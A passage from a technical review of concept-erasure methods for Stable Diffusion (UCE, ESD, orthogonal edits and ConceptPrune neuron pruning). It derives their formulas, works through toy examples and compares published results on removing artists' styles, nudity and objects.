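$$2\sum_{E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^{\top}+2\sum_{P}(Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^{\top}=0 .$$

Moving everything that contains $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the new weights:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the text space, which fewer than 768 vectors cannot do. UCE therefore also preserves the 768 coordinate directions. If the editor scales these directions to have weight $\lambda$ and preserves nothing else, the directions add $\lambda W^{\text{old}}$ to the first bracket and $\lambda$ times the identity matrix to the second, which gives TIME's solution.

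The editor sets $v^*$ to the value of a general word such as "art" to erase an artist, or to the value of an empty prompt to erase nudity. The formula works for any linear layer, not just those in cross-attention. However, for the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, an editor would have to run the denoiser to list the input vectors.

### A worked example

Suppose text vectors have three numbers and values have two. The first number of a value stands for Van Gogh's brushwork and the second for a painting in general. The original matrix is

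$$W^{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The editor wants "Van Gogh" to lead to an ordinary painting, and keeps "a painting" and "The Starry Night" as they are:

| Text | Text vector | Old value | Wanted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Van Gogh" | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "a painting" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "The Starry Night" | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The three vectors span the space, so the inverse exists without any additions. Putting them into the formula gives

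$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\1&3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&3&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the top left weight has changed, from 1 to 0. "Van Gogh" now has the value (0, 1), the same as "a painting". But "The Starry Night" still has the value (1, 1), so the later layers receive the same input as before the edit and produce the same brushwork.

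In a space of 768 dimensions, any text vector that overlaps little with the edited ones keeps nearly its old value, even if it is not on a list. An editor could therefore keep that title by accident while erasing the painter. The edit can also change a concept that no one meant to change. If "Gauguin" has the vector (0.5, 1, 0) and is on neither list, its value changes from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1), which removes whatever his style had in common with Van Gogh's.

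### Training one set of layers or the other

A few months before UCE, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, had introduced a method that trains the weights instead of solving for them. ESD needs only the concept's name $c$. A frozen copy of the model, with weights $\theta^*$, predicts the noise with and without that name, and the difference between the predictions is what the name contributes. The method trains a second copy so that, given the name, it predicts

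$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big],$$

where $x_t$ is a partly denoised image. After 1,000 training steps the name steers the picture away from the concept, with a strength set by $\eta$.

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net, including self-attention, feed-forward layers and convolutions. A comparison of two similar pictures of cars motivated this split. Only one of the pictures was made from a prompt containing the word "car". Self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures, but cross-attention did so only when the word was in the prompt.

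When the team erased Van Gogh, ESD-x removed his style from pictures whose prompts named him and barely changed other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from pictures prompted with other artists' names, so the team recommended ESD-x for named styles. In a study of five contemporary artists or series, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was the artist's own work. The average was 3.21 for the unedited model's imitations and 1.12 for those made after ESD-x editing.

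For nudity the team recommended ESD-u, because the model often draws naked bodies unprompted. On the risky prompts that Chavhan and colleagues also used, many of which do not mention nudity, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. In a separate comparison of the variants at equal strength ($\eta=3$), two automatic classifiers rated 35% of the original model's images for sexual prompts as inappropriate, compared with 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

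For objects, the record does not favour the more global variant. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes one at a time, with no list of concepts to preserve, and set the results beside those of ESD-u. ResNet-50 classified 500 images per class:

| Model | Accuracy on the erased object | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
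| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

ESD-u sometimes removed only the most distinctive features of an object, such as the crosses on a church, and left the building. UCE changed 2.2% of the U-Net's weights and erased named objects more completely, with less damage. UCE was less effective on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The original ESD paper reported a reduction of 83% on the same set of prompts.

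UCE also damaged general image quality when it erased many artists at once. With 100 artists erased and 900 preserved, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.1, compared with 31.3 for the original model. With 500 erased, the score was 21.1 and FID had risen from 14.5 to 72.4. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. Another explanation is that a matrix acting on 768 numbers generally cannot satisfy 1,000 independent constraints exactly, and the errors grow as the required outputs differ more from those of the old matrix.

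Both methods date from 2023, and researchers now use them mainly as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares against ESD-x and UCE, among others, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) compares against UCE. Later work still edits the same key and value matrices, but with different formulas. The method in *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, solves for new matrices repeatedly and ends with many of the entries at zero.

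### What the two variants imply about location

ESD's split between cross-attention and the other layers amounts to an early hypothesis that cross-attention connects a name to a concept, while the other layers contain enough of the concept to generate it when the prompt does not name it. If this is right, editing cross-attention should remove Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him, but should not remove nudity that appears unprompted.

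Later evidence on nudity is mixed. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports significantly less nudity after training the layers outside cross-attention than after training cross-attention alone. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024), however, reports that training only cross-attention with a different objective, SDD, produced significantly less nudity than ESD-x. SDD and ESD-x train the same weights, so part of ESD-x's weakness must come from its training objective rather than its choice of layers.

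The test is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that never mentions nudity can still suggest it, for instance by naming a painter of nudes. That suggestion enters the U-Net through cross-attention, so a thorough enough edit there could block it without changing the layers that draw the body. The edit would fail only on nudity that the prompt did nothing to cause. Even where ESD-u does better, it trains about 95% of the U-Net's parameters, so its success doesn't show whether the improvement comes from feed-forward layers, self-attention or convolutions.

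### Rotating the matrices instead of adding to them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, looked more closely at which properties of the key and value matrices matter. Each matrix has 768 columns, one for each number in a text vector, and a word's key or value is a weighted sum of these columns. (Sun and colleagues call the columns "neurons", which are neither the hidden units nor the weight neurons of a feed-forward layer.) They changed the matrices in three ways and looked at what happened to pictures of a cat:

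| Change | What it preserves | Pictures of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by 0.5 | Directions of the columns and angles between them | Almost no effect |
| Rotate all columns together by a small amount | Lengths of the columns and angles between them | Something other than the usual cat |
| Rotate each column separately | Lengths only | Much lower image quality overall |

They conclude that the directions of the columns carry a concept's meaning, that the columns' lengths matter little, and that the angles between columns matter for the quality of all images. They call this a toy experiment, and it consists of example pictures for one concept.

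A simpler explanation also fits the result. Halving the value matrix halves what the layer adds to each position but keeps its direction. Rotating the matrix changes that direction, and later layers, which have not been rotated to match, respond as if the layer had added something else. As with prompt swapping, we cannot tell from the result whether the value contains the details of a cat or only indicates that a cat should appear.

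The practical proposal follows from the second row of the table. UCE adds a correction to the old matrix, which changes lengths, directions and angles all at once. Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) multiplies the old matrix by a rotation $P$ (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect), so that lengths and angles stay the same. Let the columns of $C_1$ be the text vectors to erase, those of $C_*$ their replacements and those of $C_0$ the vectors to preserve. In its basic form, OCE minimises

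$$\|PWC_1-WC_*\|_F^2+\|PWC_0-WC_0\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to } P^{\top}P=I .$$

This classical problem has a known solution. The matrix $A=[WC_1, WC_0]$ holds the current values side by side, and $B=[WC_*, WC_0]$ holds the wanted values. The singular value decomposition $BA^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ factors $BA^{\top}$ into two rotations and a scaling, and dropping the scaling gives $P=UV^{\top}$.

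When an editor erases many concepts at once, the exact targets for each concept can conflict. The full method therefore works with the space that the erased concepts' values span, and matches only the preserved concepts one by one. The preserved set includes text vectors from 30,000 everyday captions.

Sun and colleagues tested OCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For five classes of object and animal, CLIP recognised the erased class in an average of 4.6% of images, down from 98.1% (UCE left 14.0%). Accuracy on the other classes stayed at 98.7%. They also erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds. A face detector's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 3.4% on these celebrities, but only from 97.5% to 94.4% on 100 others. OCE and UCE erased Van Gogh's style about equally well, with CLIP scores of 21.1 and 21.2, but OCE changed everyday pictures less. The FID between the edited and the original model's images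 was 7.15 for OCE and 14.53 for UCE.

On the risky prompts, which often don't mention nudity, the detector found sexual content at a rate of 0.52 for the original model and 0.11 after OCE, which edits only the keys and values. ESD's hypothesis that removing unprompted nudity requires editing other layers therefore looks too strong.

The other result is that a rotation erases concepts without removing any information from the weight matrix. Multiplying the rotated matrix $PW$ by $P^{\top}$ gives back the original $W$ exactly. The cat or the celebrity disappears because the layer's outputs no longer have the same effect on the rest of the network.

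### Erasing a concept or redirecting a word?

The main objection to cross-attention edits is that they redirect words but leave the model able to draw the concept. Gandikota and colleagues' own description of UCE supports this, saying that it changes the matrices "to associate keys with different concepts rather than the undesired ones". In the worked example, the edit changed what "Van Gogh" leads to, but a prompt with another title could still produce the brushwork.

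After Orgad and colleagues used TIME to edit the names of professions so that the model would draw more men, prompts of the form "a female [profession]" still produced women in 99.7% of images, compared with 100% before. TIME's success also correlated (0.73) with how well the unedited model could draw the destination prompt. An edit of this kind connects a word to something the model can already draw. It does not give the model a new ability, and there is little reason to expect it to destroy the model's ability to draw what the word produced before.

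*CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for removing one specified concept without considering others that are close to it in meaning. A user could then ask for the same thing with a synonym or another description.

The best defense of editing is an experiment in the ESD paper. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that avoid its name, such as "Parisian Iron Lady" and "A famous landmark of Paris". They then prompted the edited models with the tower's name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 after an edit. They report similar results when they erased the name and prompted with the descriptions. They conclude that the method responds to the meaning of words and not only to the words used.

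This refutes the simplest version of the objection, that an edit works like a list of banned words. But the tower still appeared about half as often as before, and the text encoder can explain the drop. It gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings, so an edit to one phrase also affects the others, as TIME's change to "a dog" affected "a puppy". An edit that redirects related phrases in this way would produce the same result even if every layer that draws the tower were intact.

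Sun and colleagues also tested OCE with adversarial editing, which finds text vectors that still produce the erased concept and edits those too. On two collections of prompts designed to defeat erasure, the success rates for nudity fell from 0.63 and 0.98 in the original model to 0.12 and 0.05 with plain OCE, and to 0.01 and 0.00 with the adversarial version. This may be enough for a developer if the public can use the model only by typing prompts. It is much less useful as evidence of where the concept is stored, because blocking every route through cross-attention would remove the concept from the pictures even if all the knowledge needed to draw it were in other layers.

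## How does ConceptPrune find concept neurons in feed-forward layers?

ConceptPrune finds the feed-forward weights that contribute more when the prompt names the concept, then sets them to zero. It does not change the key and value matrices of cross-attention.

The approach comes from research on language models. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described a feed-forward layer as a list of memories, one per hidden unit. The unit's weights in the first matrix are a "key", a pattern that the input may match. Its weights in the second matrix are a "value", which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the match. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) To find these patterns, the team picked 160 hidden units at random from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that activated each unit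 most. The students found at least one pattern for every unit and an average of 3.6 per unit. Some units matched text about TV shows, for example, and others matched text that stops partway through a time range. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, so the output was usually a blend of hundreds of values.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for hidden units tied to a particular task. They adapted the language model RoBERTa to tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, then tested how well each hidden unit could do the task alone, predicting "positive" when its activation was above its average and "negative" otherwise. For some tasks, the best unit was right about as often as the whole model. Adding noise to the best units reduced accuracy much more than adding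 the same noise to randomly chosen units. Chavhan and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their search for similar units in Stable Diffusion.

### A score for each weight

ConceptPrune ranks weights using a score from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). The effect of deleting a weight depends on the size of its input as well as the weight itself, so deleting a network's smallest weights can still change its output a lot when some inputs are much larger than others. For example, if $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has weights 1 and 2 and inputs 100 and 1, deleting the smaller weight changes the output by 100, while deleting the larger one changes it by only 2.

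Wanda therefore multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per example and one column per input. The score of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2 ,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the norm of column $j$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This has a direct interpretation. If $W_{ij}$ alone becomes zero, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}X_j$ over the examples, and the length of that change is exactly $S_{ij}$. The score says nothing about how the effects of several deleted weights combine. They may add up or cancel.

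Wanda compares the weights within each row of the matrix, which all feed the same output, and deletes those with the lowest scores. Deleting half the weights of the language model LLaMA 7B this way reduced its mean accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 54.2%, while deleting the smallest weights instead reduced it to 46.9%. Sun and colleagues found that comparing within rows worked better than comparing across a whole layer in language models, but not in image classifiers. ConceptPrune also compares within rows, but whether this helps in an image generator is an open question.

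ConceptPrune reverses Wanda's rule by deleting weights with high scores. Some high-scoring weights matter for pictures of every kind, so the method also compares pictures with and without a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, to find the weights specific to it.

### From pairs of prompts to a mask

Chavhan and colleagues write 20 pairs of prompts for an artist's style, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat". The target prompt includes the concept and the reference prompt leaves it out. For nudity, the target describes a photo of a naked person and the reference omits "naked". For most objects, the target describes the object in a scene, such as a parachute in a park, and the reference describes only the scene. Both prompts in a pair start from the same random noise, so any difference between the two runs comes from the text.

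The object pairs are less closely matched than the style pairs. A plain cat and a cat in Van Gogh's style share most of their content, but a park with a parachute differs from an empty park both in having a large object and in that object being a parachute. Hidden units that respond to foreground objects in general could therefore be mistaken for parachute units. A reference prompt with another object in the same park would exclude more of them.

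The model generates a picture for each prompt in 50 steps. At every step, ConceptPrune records the hidden vectors $h$ at all image positions in each of the 16 feed-forward layers. For each layer and timestep $t$, it stacks the vectors from the target prompts as rows of a matrix $H^*_t$ and those from the reference prompts as rows of $H_t$. With 20 prompts, each matrix for a layer on the finest grid (64 × 64 positions) has 81,920 rows, one per position in each picture, and 1,280 columns, one per hidden unit. The norm of a column measures how active that unit was across all the pictures.

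They then compute Wanda scores for the second matrix, once for each set of prompts:

$$S^*_t[i,j]=|W_2[i,j]|\cdot\|H^*_t[:,j]\|_2,\qquad S_t[i,j]=|W_2[i,j]|\cdot\|H_t[:,j]\|_2 .$$

A weight neuron $W_2[i,j]$ counts as skilled at timestep $t$ if it meets two conditions:

1. Its target score $S^*_t[i,j]$ is among the top $k$% in row $i$.
2. Its target score is higher than its reference score, $S^*_t[i,j]>S_t[i,j]$.

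For artists and objects, $k$ is 2%, or about 25 of the 1,280 weights in the shortest rows and about 102 of the 5,120 in the longest. For nudity, $k$ is 1%.

The second condition is simpler than it looks. Both scores contain the same weight, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$\|H^*_t[:,j]\|_2>\|H_t[:,j]\|_2 .$$

The outcome depends only on whether hidden unit $j$ is more active with the concept than without it, so it is the same for every nonzero weight in column $j$. The size of a weight affects only its rank within the row. ConceptPrune can delete some of a unit's outgoing weights and keep others, but its evidence about the concept applies only to whole hidden units. The choice among a unit's weights reflects how much each weight matters to its output in the target pictures, and Van Gogh's style is only one part of those pictures.

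The comparison also has no minimum margin, so a unit whose norm rises from 100 to 100.1 passes just as one whose norm doubles does. If two sets of prompts differed in nothing that a layer responds to, chance would decide every comparison, and about half of the top-ranked weights would still pass and form a mask. Getting a mask is therefore no evidence that the layer contains units for the concept. That evidence has to come from the images generated after pruning.

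ConceptPrune never selects a hidden unit that is active in ordinary pictures but inactive in Van Gogh-style ones, because the unit's norm is lower with the concept. That inactivity may still be part of how the model produces the style, and Wang and colleagues counted units of this kind as skill neurons too. The norm also ignores sign. GEGLU allows a unit's activity to be negative, so a unit that switches from strongly positive to equally strongly negative keeps the same norm.

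Each timestep gives a mask $M_t$, with a 1 for every skilled neuron. ConceptPrune combines the masks of the first $\hat t$ steps, usually ten, by taking their union. A weight that is skilled at any of these steps becomes zero:

$$\hat W_2 = W_2\odot\neg\Big(\bigvee_{\text{first }\hat t\text{ steps}} M_t\Big).$$

The pruned matrix then permanently replaces the original, so the zeros apply at all 50 steps, even though the masks come from the first ten.

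### One row, worked through

Take a row with four weights, set $k$ to 50% so that two of them can qualify at each step, and use two timesteps.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Step 1: norm with the concept | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Step 1: norm without it | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Step 1: target score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
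| Step 2: norm with the concept | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Step 2: norm without it | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Step 2: target score | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

At step 1, weights 1 and 2 have the highest target scores. Only weight 1 is skilled, because its hidden unit is more active with the concept than without it (6 against 2). The hidden unit behind weight 2 is less active with the concept (2 against 3). The mask for this step is therefore {1}.

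At step 2, weights 3 and 2 have the highest scores. Weight 3 passes the comparison (12 against 5) and weight 2 fails it again, so the mask is {3}. Weight 1 would also have passed (3 against 2), but it is no longer in the top half of the row. The union is {1, 3}, and the pruned row is (0, −1.0, 0, 0.8).

Pruning this row also affects ordinary pictures. At step 1, the hidden unit behind weight 3 is as active without the concept as with it, and its contribution to a plain picture has a norm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Weight 1 contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The pruned model loses both contributions whatever the prompt. The selection rule doesn't limit this loss, because it tests only whether a unit is more active with the concept, not how much ordinary pictures depend on it. The pruned model can therefore still draw ordinary pictures only if the remaining weights are enough.

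A weight needs to qualify at only one step to enter the union, as each of the two deleted weights in the example did. *Forget-It-All* (2026), a later pruning method that scores the same kind of weights, requires more consistency. It adds up a weight's response over all denoising steps and combines this with the share of steps at which the weight ranks near the top of its layer. A weight that stands out at a single early step would enter ConceptPrune's mask but score poorly on the second measure.

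### Why the first ten steps?

To choose $\hat t$, Chavhan and colleagues tried values from 1 to 15 on two prompts, "A painting in the style of Van Gogh" and "A parachute in a park", each testing one concept. They judged the resulting pictures by eye and report no scores for this comparison. When the mask came from too few steps, the concept often remained. Beyond ten steps, picture quality declined. They settled on ten steps for artists and objects and nine for nudity.

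ConceptPrune explains that the model settles style and the shapes of objects early and adds fine detail later, so the relevant hidden units are most active in the early steps. It cites earlier work on compressing diffusion models in support. However, it summarises that work as finding that earlier timesteps deal with edges and colours and later ones with objects and shapes, which fits poorly with finding neurons for parachutes in the first ten steps. The two teams may be using "early" for opposite ends of the process.

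The number of weights removed could explain the deteriorating pictures equally well, whichever steps those weights came from. Each additional step can only add weights to the union, so a mask from 15 steps is at least as large as one from ten. One could test this explanation by building a mask of the same size from steps 31 to 40 and checking whether it erases the concept as well. Without such a test, the search supports ten steps as a practical setting but does not show when the model forms Van Gogh's style. Ten is not a general optimum either, since Chavhan and colleagues used 20 steps and a $k$ of 5% in one experiment on gender.

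ConceptPrune chose $k$ for each concept by varying it between 0.5% and 5%, measuring the CLIP score on prompts for the concept and on everyday captions, and looking for a good compromise between the two scores. For Van Gogh, 2% and 2.5% both erased the style well with little loss elsewhere.

### How much of the network the mask removes

When $k$ is 2%, each timestep can select at most 2% of the weights in the second matrix, so ten timesteps could select up to 20%. The masks Chavhan and colleagues report cover only about 1% to 3%. Either each timestep selects mostly the same weights, or most of the top-ranked weights fail the comparison with the reference prompts.

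They put the total at roughly 0.12% of the model's weights. A mask covering 2% of the second matrices deletes about 0.99 million weights, or 0.115% of the U-Net, and a mask covering 3% would delete 0.17%. Li and colleagues also give 0.99 million for the parachute mask. This is almost exactly 2% of the second matrices, so they may have calculated it from the setting for $k$ rather than by counting zeros.

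A million weights is a small share of the U-Net, but the first condition restricts the choice to the weights with the largest effects in their rows. Deleting the top 2% of a row by Wanda score will disturb its output far more than deleting a random 2%, so the small percentage is stronger evidence of how unequal the weights are than of how compact the concept is.

As a control, Chavhan and colleagues deleted "unskilled" neurons, whose target score is lower than their reference score. In their example pictures, deleting the skilled neurons removed Van Gogh's style and kept the object, while deleting the unskilled ones damaged the object and kept the style. This is good evidence that comparing prompts separates neurons with different roles, and that the style doesn't vanish after just any damage to important weights. But the evidence is limited to example pictures, and none of the paper's tables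 compares the mask with an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or with a mask made for an unrelated concept. Wang and colleagues had included the random comparison in their work on language models.

### Results on styles, nudity and objects

Chavhan and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí from Stable Diffusion 1.5, one at a time. Each of the 50 test prompts per artist gave a painting's title followed by the artist's name. The table compares ConceptPrune with UCE and two other methods from their comparison, MACE and Selective Amnesia. MACE combines closed-form edits with a small amount of training, while Selective Amnesia retrains the whole denoiser.

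| Model | CLIP score on the erased artists (lower is better) | FID on everyday captions (lower is better) | CLIP score on everyday captions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 42.1 | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 28.2 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 27.1 | 14.7 | 31.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 16.9 | 29.9 |

ConceptPrune has a slightly lower average score on the erased artists than the other three methods, but the results vary by artist. Selective Amnesia removed Van Gogh more thoroughly than ConceptPrune (24.5 against 29.2), while ConceptPrune removed Picasso more thoroughly (25.3 against 30.9). ConceptPrune also damaged everyday pictures more than the other three methods did, although Chavhan and colleagues cite its low FID as a strength.

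A low CLIP score is also an ambiguous sign of success here. The prompts contain a painting's title, so a picture scores lower if it leaves out either the style or the painting's subject, and it is hard to tell from the score alone which is missing.

Chavhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL, which have their own U-Nets. ConceptPrune scored lower than UCE on the erased artists in nine of ten cases, all except Dalí in SDXL. So the method doesn't depend on the weights of version 1.5.

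On the risky prompts, ConceptPrune reduced the number of pictures with nudity by 94.1%, compared with 88% for ESD and 85.6% for UCE. The UCE paper had reported much smaller reductions on the same prompts, 64% for ESD and 49% for UCE. The two papers' figures for UCE differ by 37 percentage points, far more than ConceptPrune's lead, so the ranking is meaningful only within this one test.

The test on objects used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same ten classes as the UCE paper. These are the averages, as ResNet-50 labelled the pictures:

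| Method | Accuracy on the erased object | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.5% | 66.9% |
| UCE | 2.7% | 80.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 1.7% | 85.9% |

ConceptPrune reduced accuracy to zero for six of the ten classes. Parachute was the hardest to remove, at 7%, followed by church at 6%.

The figure for the other nine classes looks too high. Gandikota and colleagues measured 78.2% for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, and there is no obvious reason why deleting weights would make a model better at drawing golf balls and chain saws. A more likely cause is a difference in prompts or random seeds, because Chavhan and colleagues ran only their own method and copied the other results from earlier papers. Their paper also gives two values for preserved accuracy after erasing English springer spaniels, 80.1% in the results behind this average and 93.7% elsewhere. The low accuracy on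 erased objects is reliable, but ConceptPrune may not preserve other objects better than UCE does.

To erase several objects at once, ConceptPrune takes the union of the objects' masks. Accuracy on the erased classes was 7%, compared with 4% for UCE. On everyday captions, ConceptPrune had a slightly better FID (17.5 against 17.7) and a worse CLIP score (29.9 against 31.0). The paper warns that a union over very many objects may lower the quality of all images. This follows from the method, since each new concept removes more weights.

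### Pruning a choice that the prompt leaves open

Chavhan and colleagues also used the procedure on gender. The target prompts named men ("a photo of a man", "a photo of a father") and the reference prompts named women, or the other way round. Deleting the "male" neurons should make the model draw women. They tested this on 35 professions, using CLIP to classify the person in the picture, and report that pruning reversed the gender in 87% of cases, give or take 12 points. Failures were more common for professions with a strong gender bias, such as carpenter and secretary, where the person sometimes disappeared from the picture. Their list of male words includes the gender-neutral word "person", an odd choice for an experiment on what the model assumes by default.

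When a prompt names a profession but not a gender, the model fills in the gender. Zaleska and colleagues attribute such unspecified details to self-attention layers. ConceptPrune changed the same kind of detail by deleting weights in feed-forward layers. The two teams used different prompts and measures, so their results can't be ranked, but the success of pruning makes it harder to attribute these details to self-attention alone.

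### A re-test by a rival team

Most of these numbers come from the team that invented ConceptPrune. Li and colleagues had no reason to favor it, since they propose a competing method, CeFlune, which finds a few linear layers that respond to a concept and retrains only those. They compared CeFlune with 15 existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using released weights where available and the original code and settings otherwise.

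The study covers nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, and after screening for concepts that the unedited model draws reliably, the team randomly selected 200 prompts per concept. It used a separate set of 200 captions of everyday photographs to test general quality. The erasure rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests one picture per prompt. With 200 pictures, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction.

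| Erasure rate | Unedited | UCE | ESD | ConceptPrune | CeFlune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.0% | 79.0% | 68.5% | 85.5% | 94.0% |
| Van Gogh | 0.0% | 43.5% | 90.0% | 74.5% | 99.0% |
| Church | 1.5% | 43.5% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| Garbage truck | 3.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Parachute | 23.5% | 70.5% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Tench | 32.0% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
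| Mean | 14.17% | 68.67% | 86.00% | 88.17% | 96.83% |
| CLIP score on everyday captions | 25.75 | 25.65 | 24.99 | 25.56 | 24.57 |

ConceptPrune's mean erasure rate was 88.17%, and its CLIP score on everyday captions was 25.56, close to the unedited model's 25.75. Six of the 15 existing methods, and CeFlune, erased more, but all seven had lower CLIP scores. No method in the comparison did better than ConceptPrune on both measures, so it is among the best available compromises between the two on this model.

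Li and colleagues also timed how long each method takes to erase the concept of a parachute. ConceptPrune took 23 minutes on their hardware, ESD nearly three and a half hours and UCE 1.4 seconds. ConceptPrune needs no training, but unlike UCE it has to generate images first.

The re-test found a smaller reduction in nudity than the original paper did, 81% rather than 94%. The 81% comes from converting the erasure rates into the unit that Chavhan and colleagues used, the share of pictures with nudity, which fell from 75% to 14.5%. However, Li and colleagues' prompts all ask for nudity, whereas many of the risky prompts in the earlier test only hint at it. Avoiding nudity after a direct request may take more of the model's remaining capacity, or the request may activate other hidden units that the mask left in place.

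Van Gogh is the weakest result, at 74.5%. The strict rule for detecting a style can't fully explain this, since ESD reached 90% under the same rule. With the Van Gogh mask, the CLIP score for everyday pictures was 26.01, slightly above the unedited model's. The masks for church, garbage truck and parachute lowered it to between 25.20 and 25.34. These differences are small and come from only 200 captions, but they would be expected if object masks include more general-purpose units than style masks because the reference prompts for objects describe a scene with nothing in front of it.

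## Do feed-forward layers hold more concept neurons than attention layers?

ConceptPrune can erase a concept by zeroing weights in the feed-forward layers. In an appendix, Chavhan and colleagues tried the same procedure on attention layers and found that pruning the second feed-forward matrices worked best by a wide margin. However, they removed far fewer weights from attention layers than from feed-forward layers, and their way of choosing weights probably suits feed-forward layers better. Other researchers have found small groups of attention weights that control a concept.

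### One procedure in four places

The test covers four groups of matrices: the second and first feed-forward matrices of the U-Net, the value matrices of its cross-attention layers, and the second feed-forward matrices of the CLIP text encoder. In each group, ConceptPrune zeroes weights that rank in the top 2% of their row and whose input is larger with the concept than without it. These are the results for nudity and for five artists, where a lower CLIP score means that less of the artist's work remains:

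| | Second feed-forward | First feed-forward | Cross-attention values | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in nudity | 94.1% | 67.8% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| Van Gogh, CLIP score | 29.2 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 33.2 |
| Monet, CLIP score | 23.6 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Leonardo da Vinci, CLIP score | 26.5 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Picasso, CLIP score | 25.3 | 26.5 | 27.7 | 28.7 |
| Dalí, CLIP score | 29.8 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

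Pruning the second feed-forward matrices worked best on nudity and on four of the five artists. The unedited model produced 796 pictures with nudity, so the four reductions left about 47, 256, 428 and 724. For Dalí, the fifth artist, pruning the value matrices gave a lower score. We can't tell whether this pruning removed his style more thoroughly or just damaged the pictures more, because the appendix gives no score on everyday captions for the value matrices.

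For objects, Chavhan and colleagues report both the accuracy on the erased class, which should be low, and the accuracy on the other classes, which should stay high:

| Erased / other classes | Tench | French horn | English springer | Parachute | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward | 0.0% / 90.1% | 1.9% / 74.5% | 0.0% / 93.7% | 6.9% / 72.8% | 2.2% / 82.8% |
| First feed-forward | 47.0% / 87.1% | 17.0% / 74.8% | 46.2% / 90.0% | 21.0% / 62.2% | 32.8% / 78.5% |
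| Cross-attention values | 21.2% / 73.4% | 31.4% / 79.2% | 32.8% / 89.2% | 32.0% / 69.2% | 29.4% / 77.8% |
| Text encoder | 39.0% / 89.2% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 1.0% / 42.3% | 38.0% / 47.8% | 24.0% / 62.9% |

Pruning the second feed-forward matrices again erased the most for every object. The accuracies on the other classes are less reliable. For the French horn, the paper reports 74.5% in this comparison and 88.2% in its main results, although both figures should describe the same pruned model. This 13.7-point difference is much larger than the gaps between the three U-Net groups in the last column.

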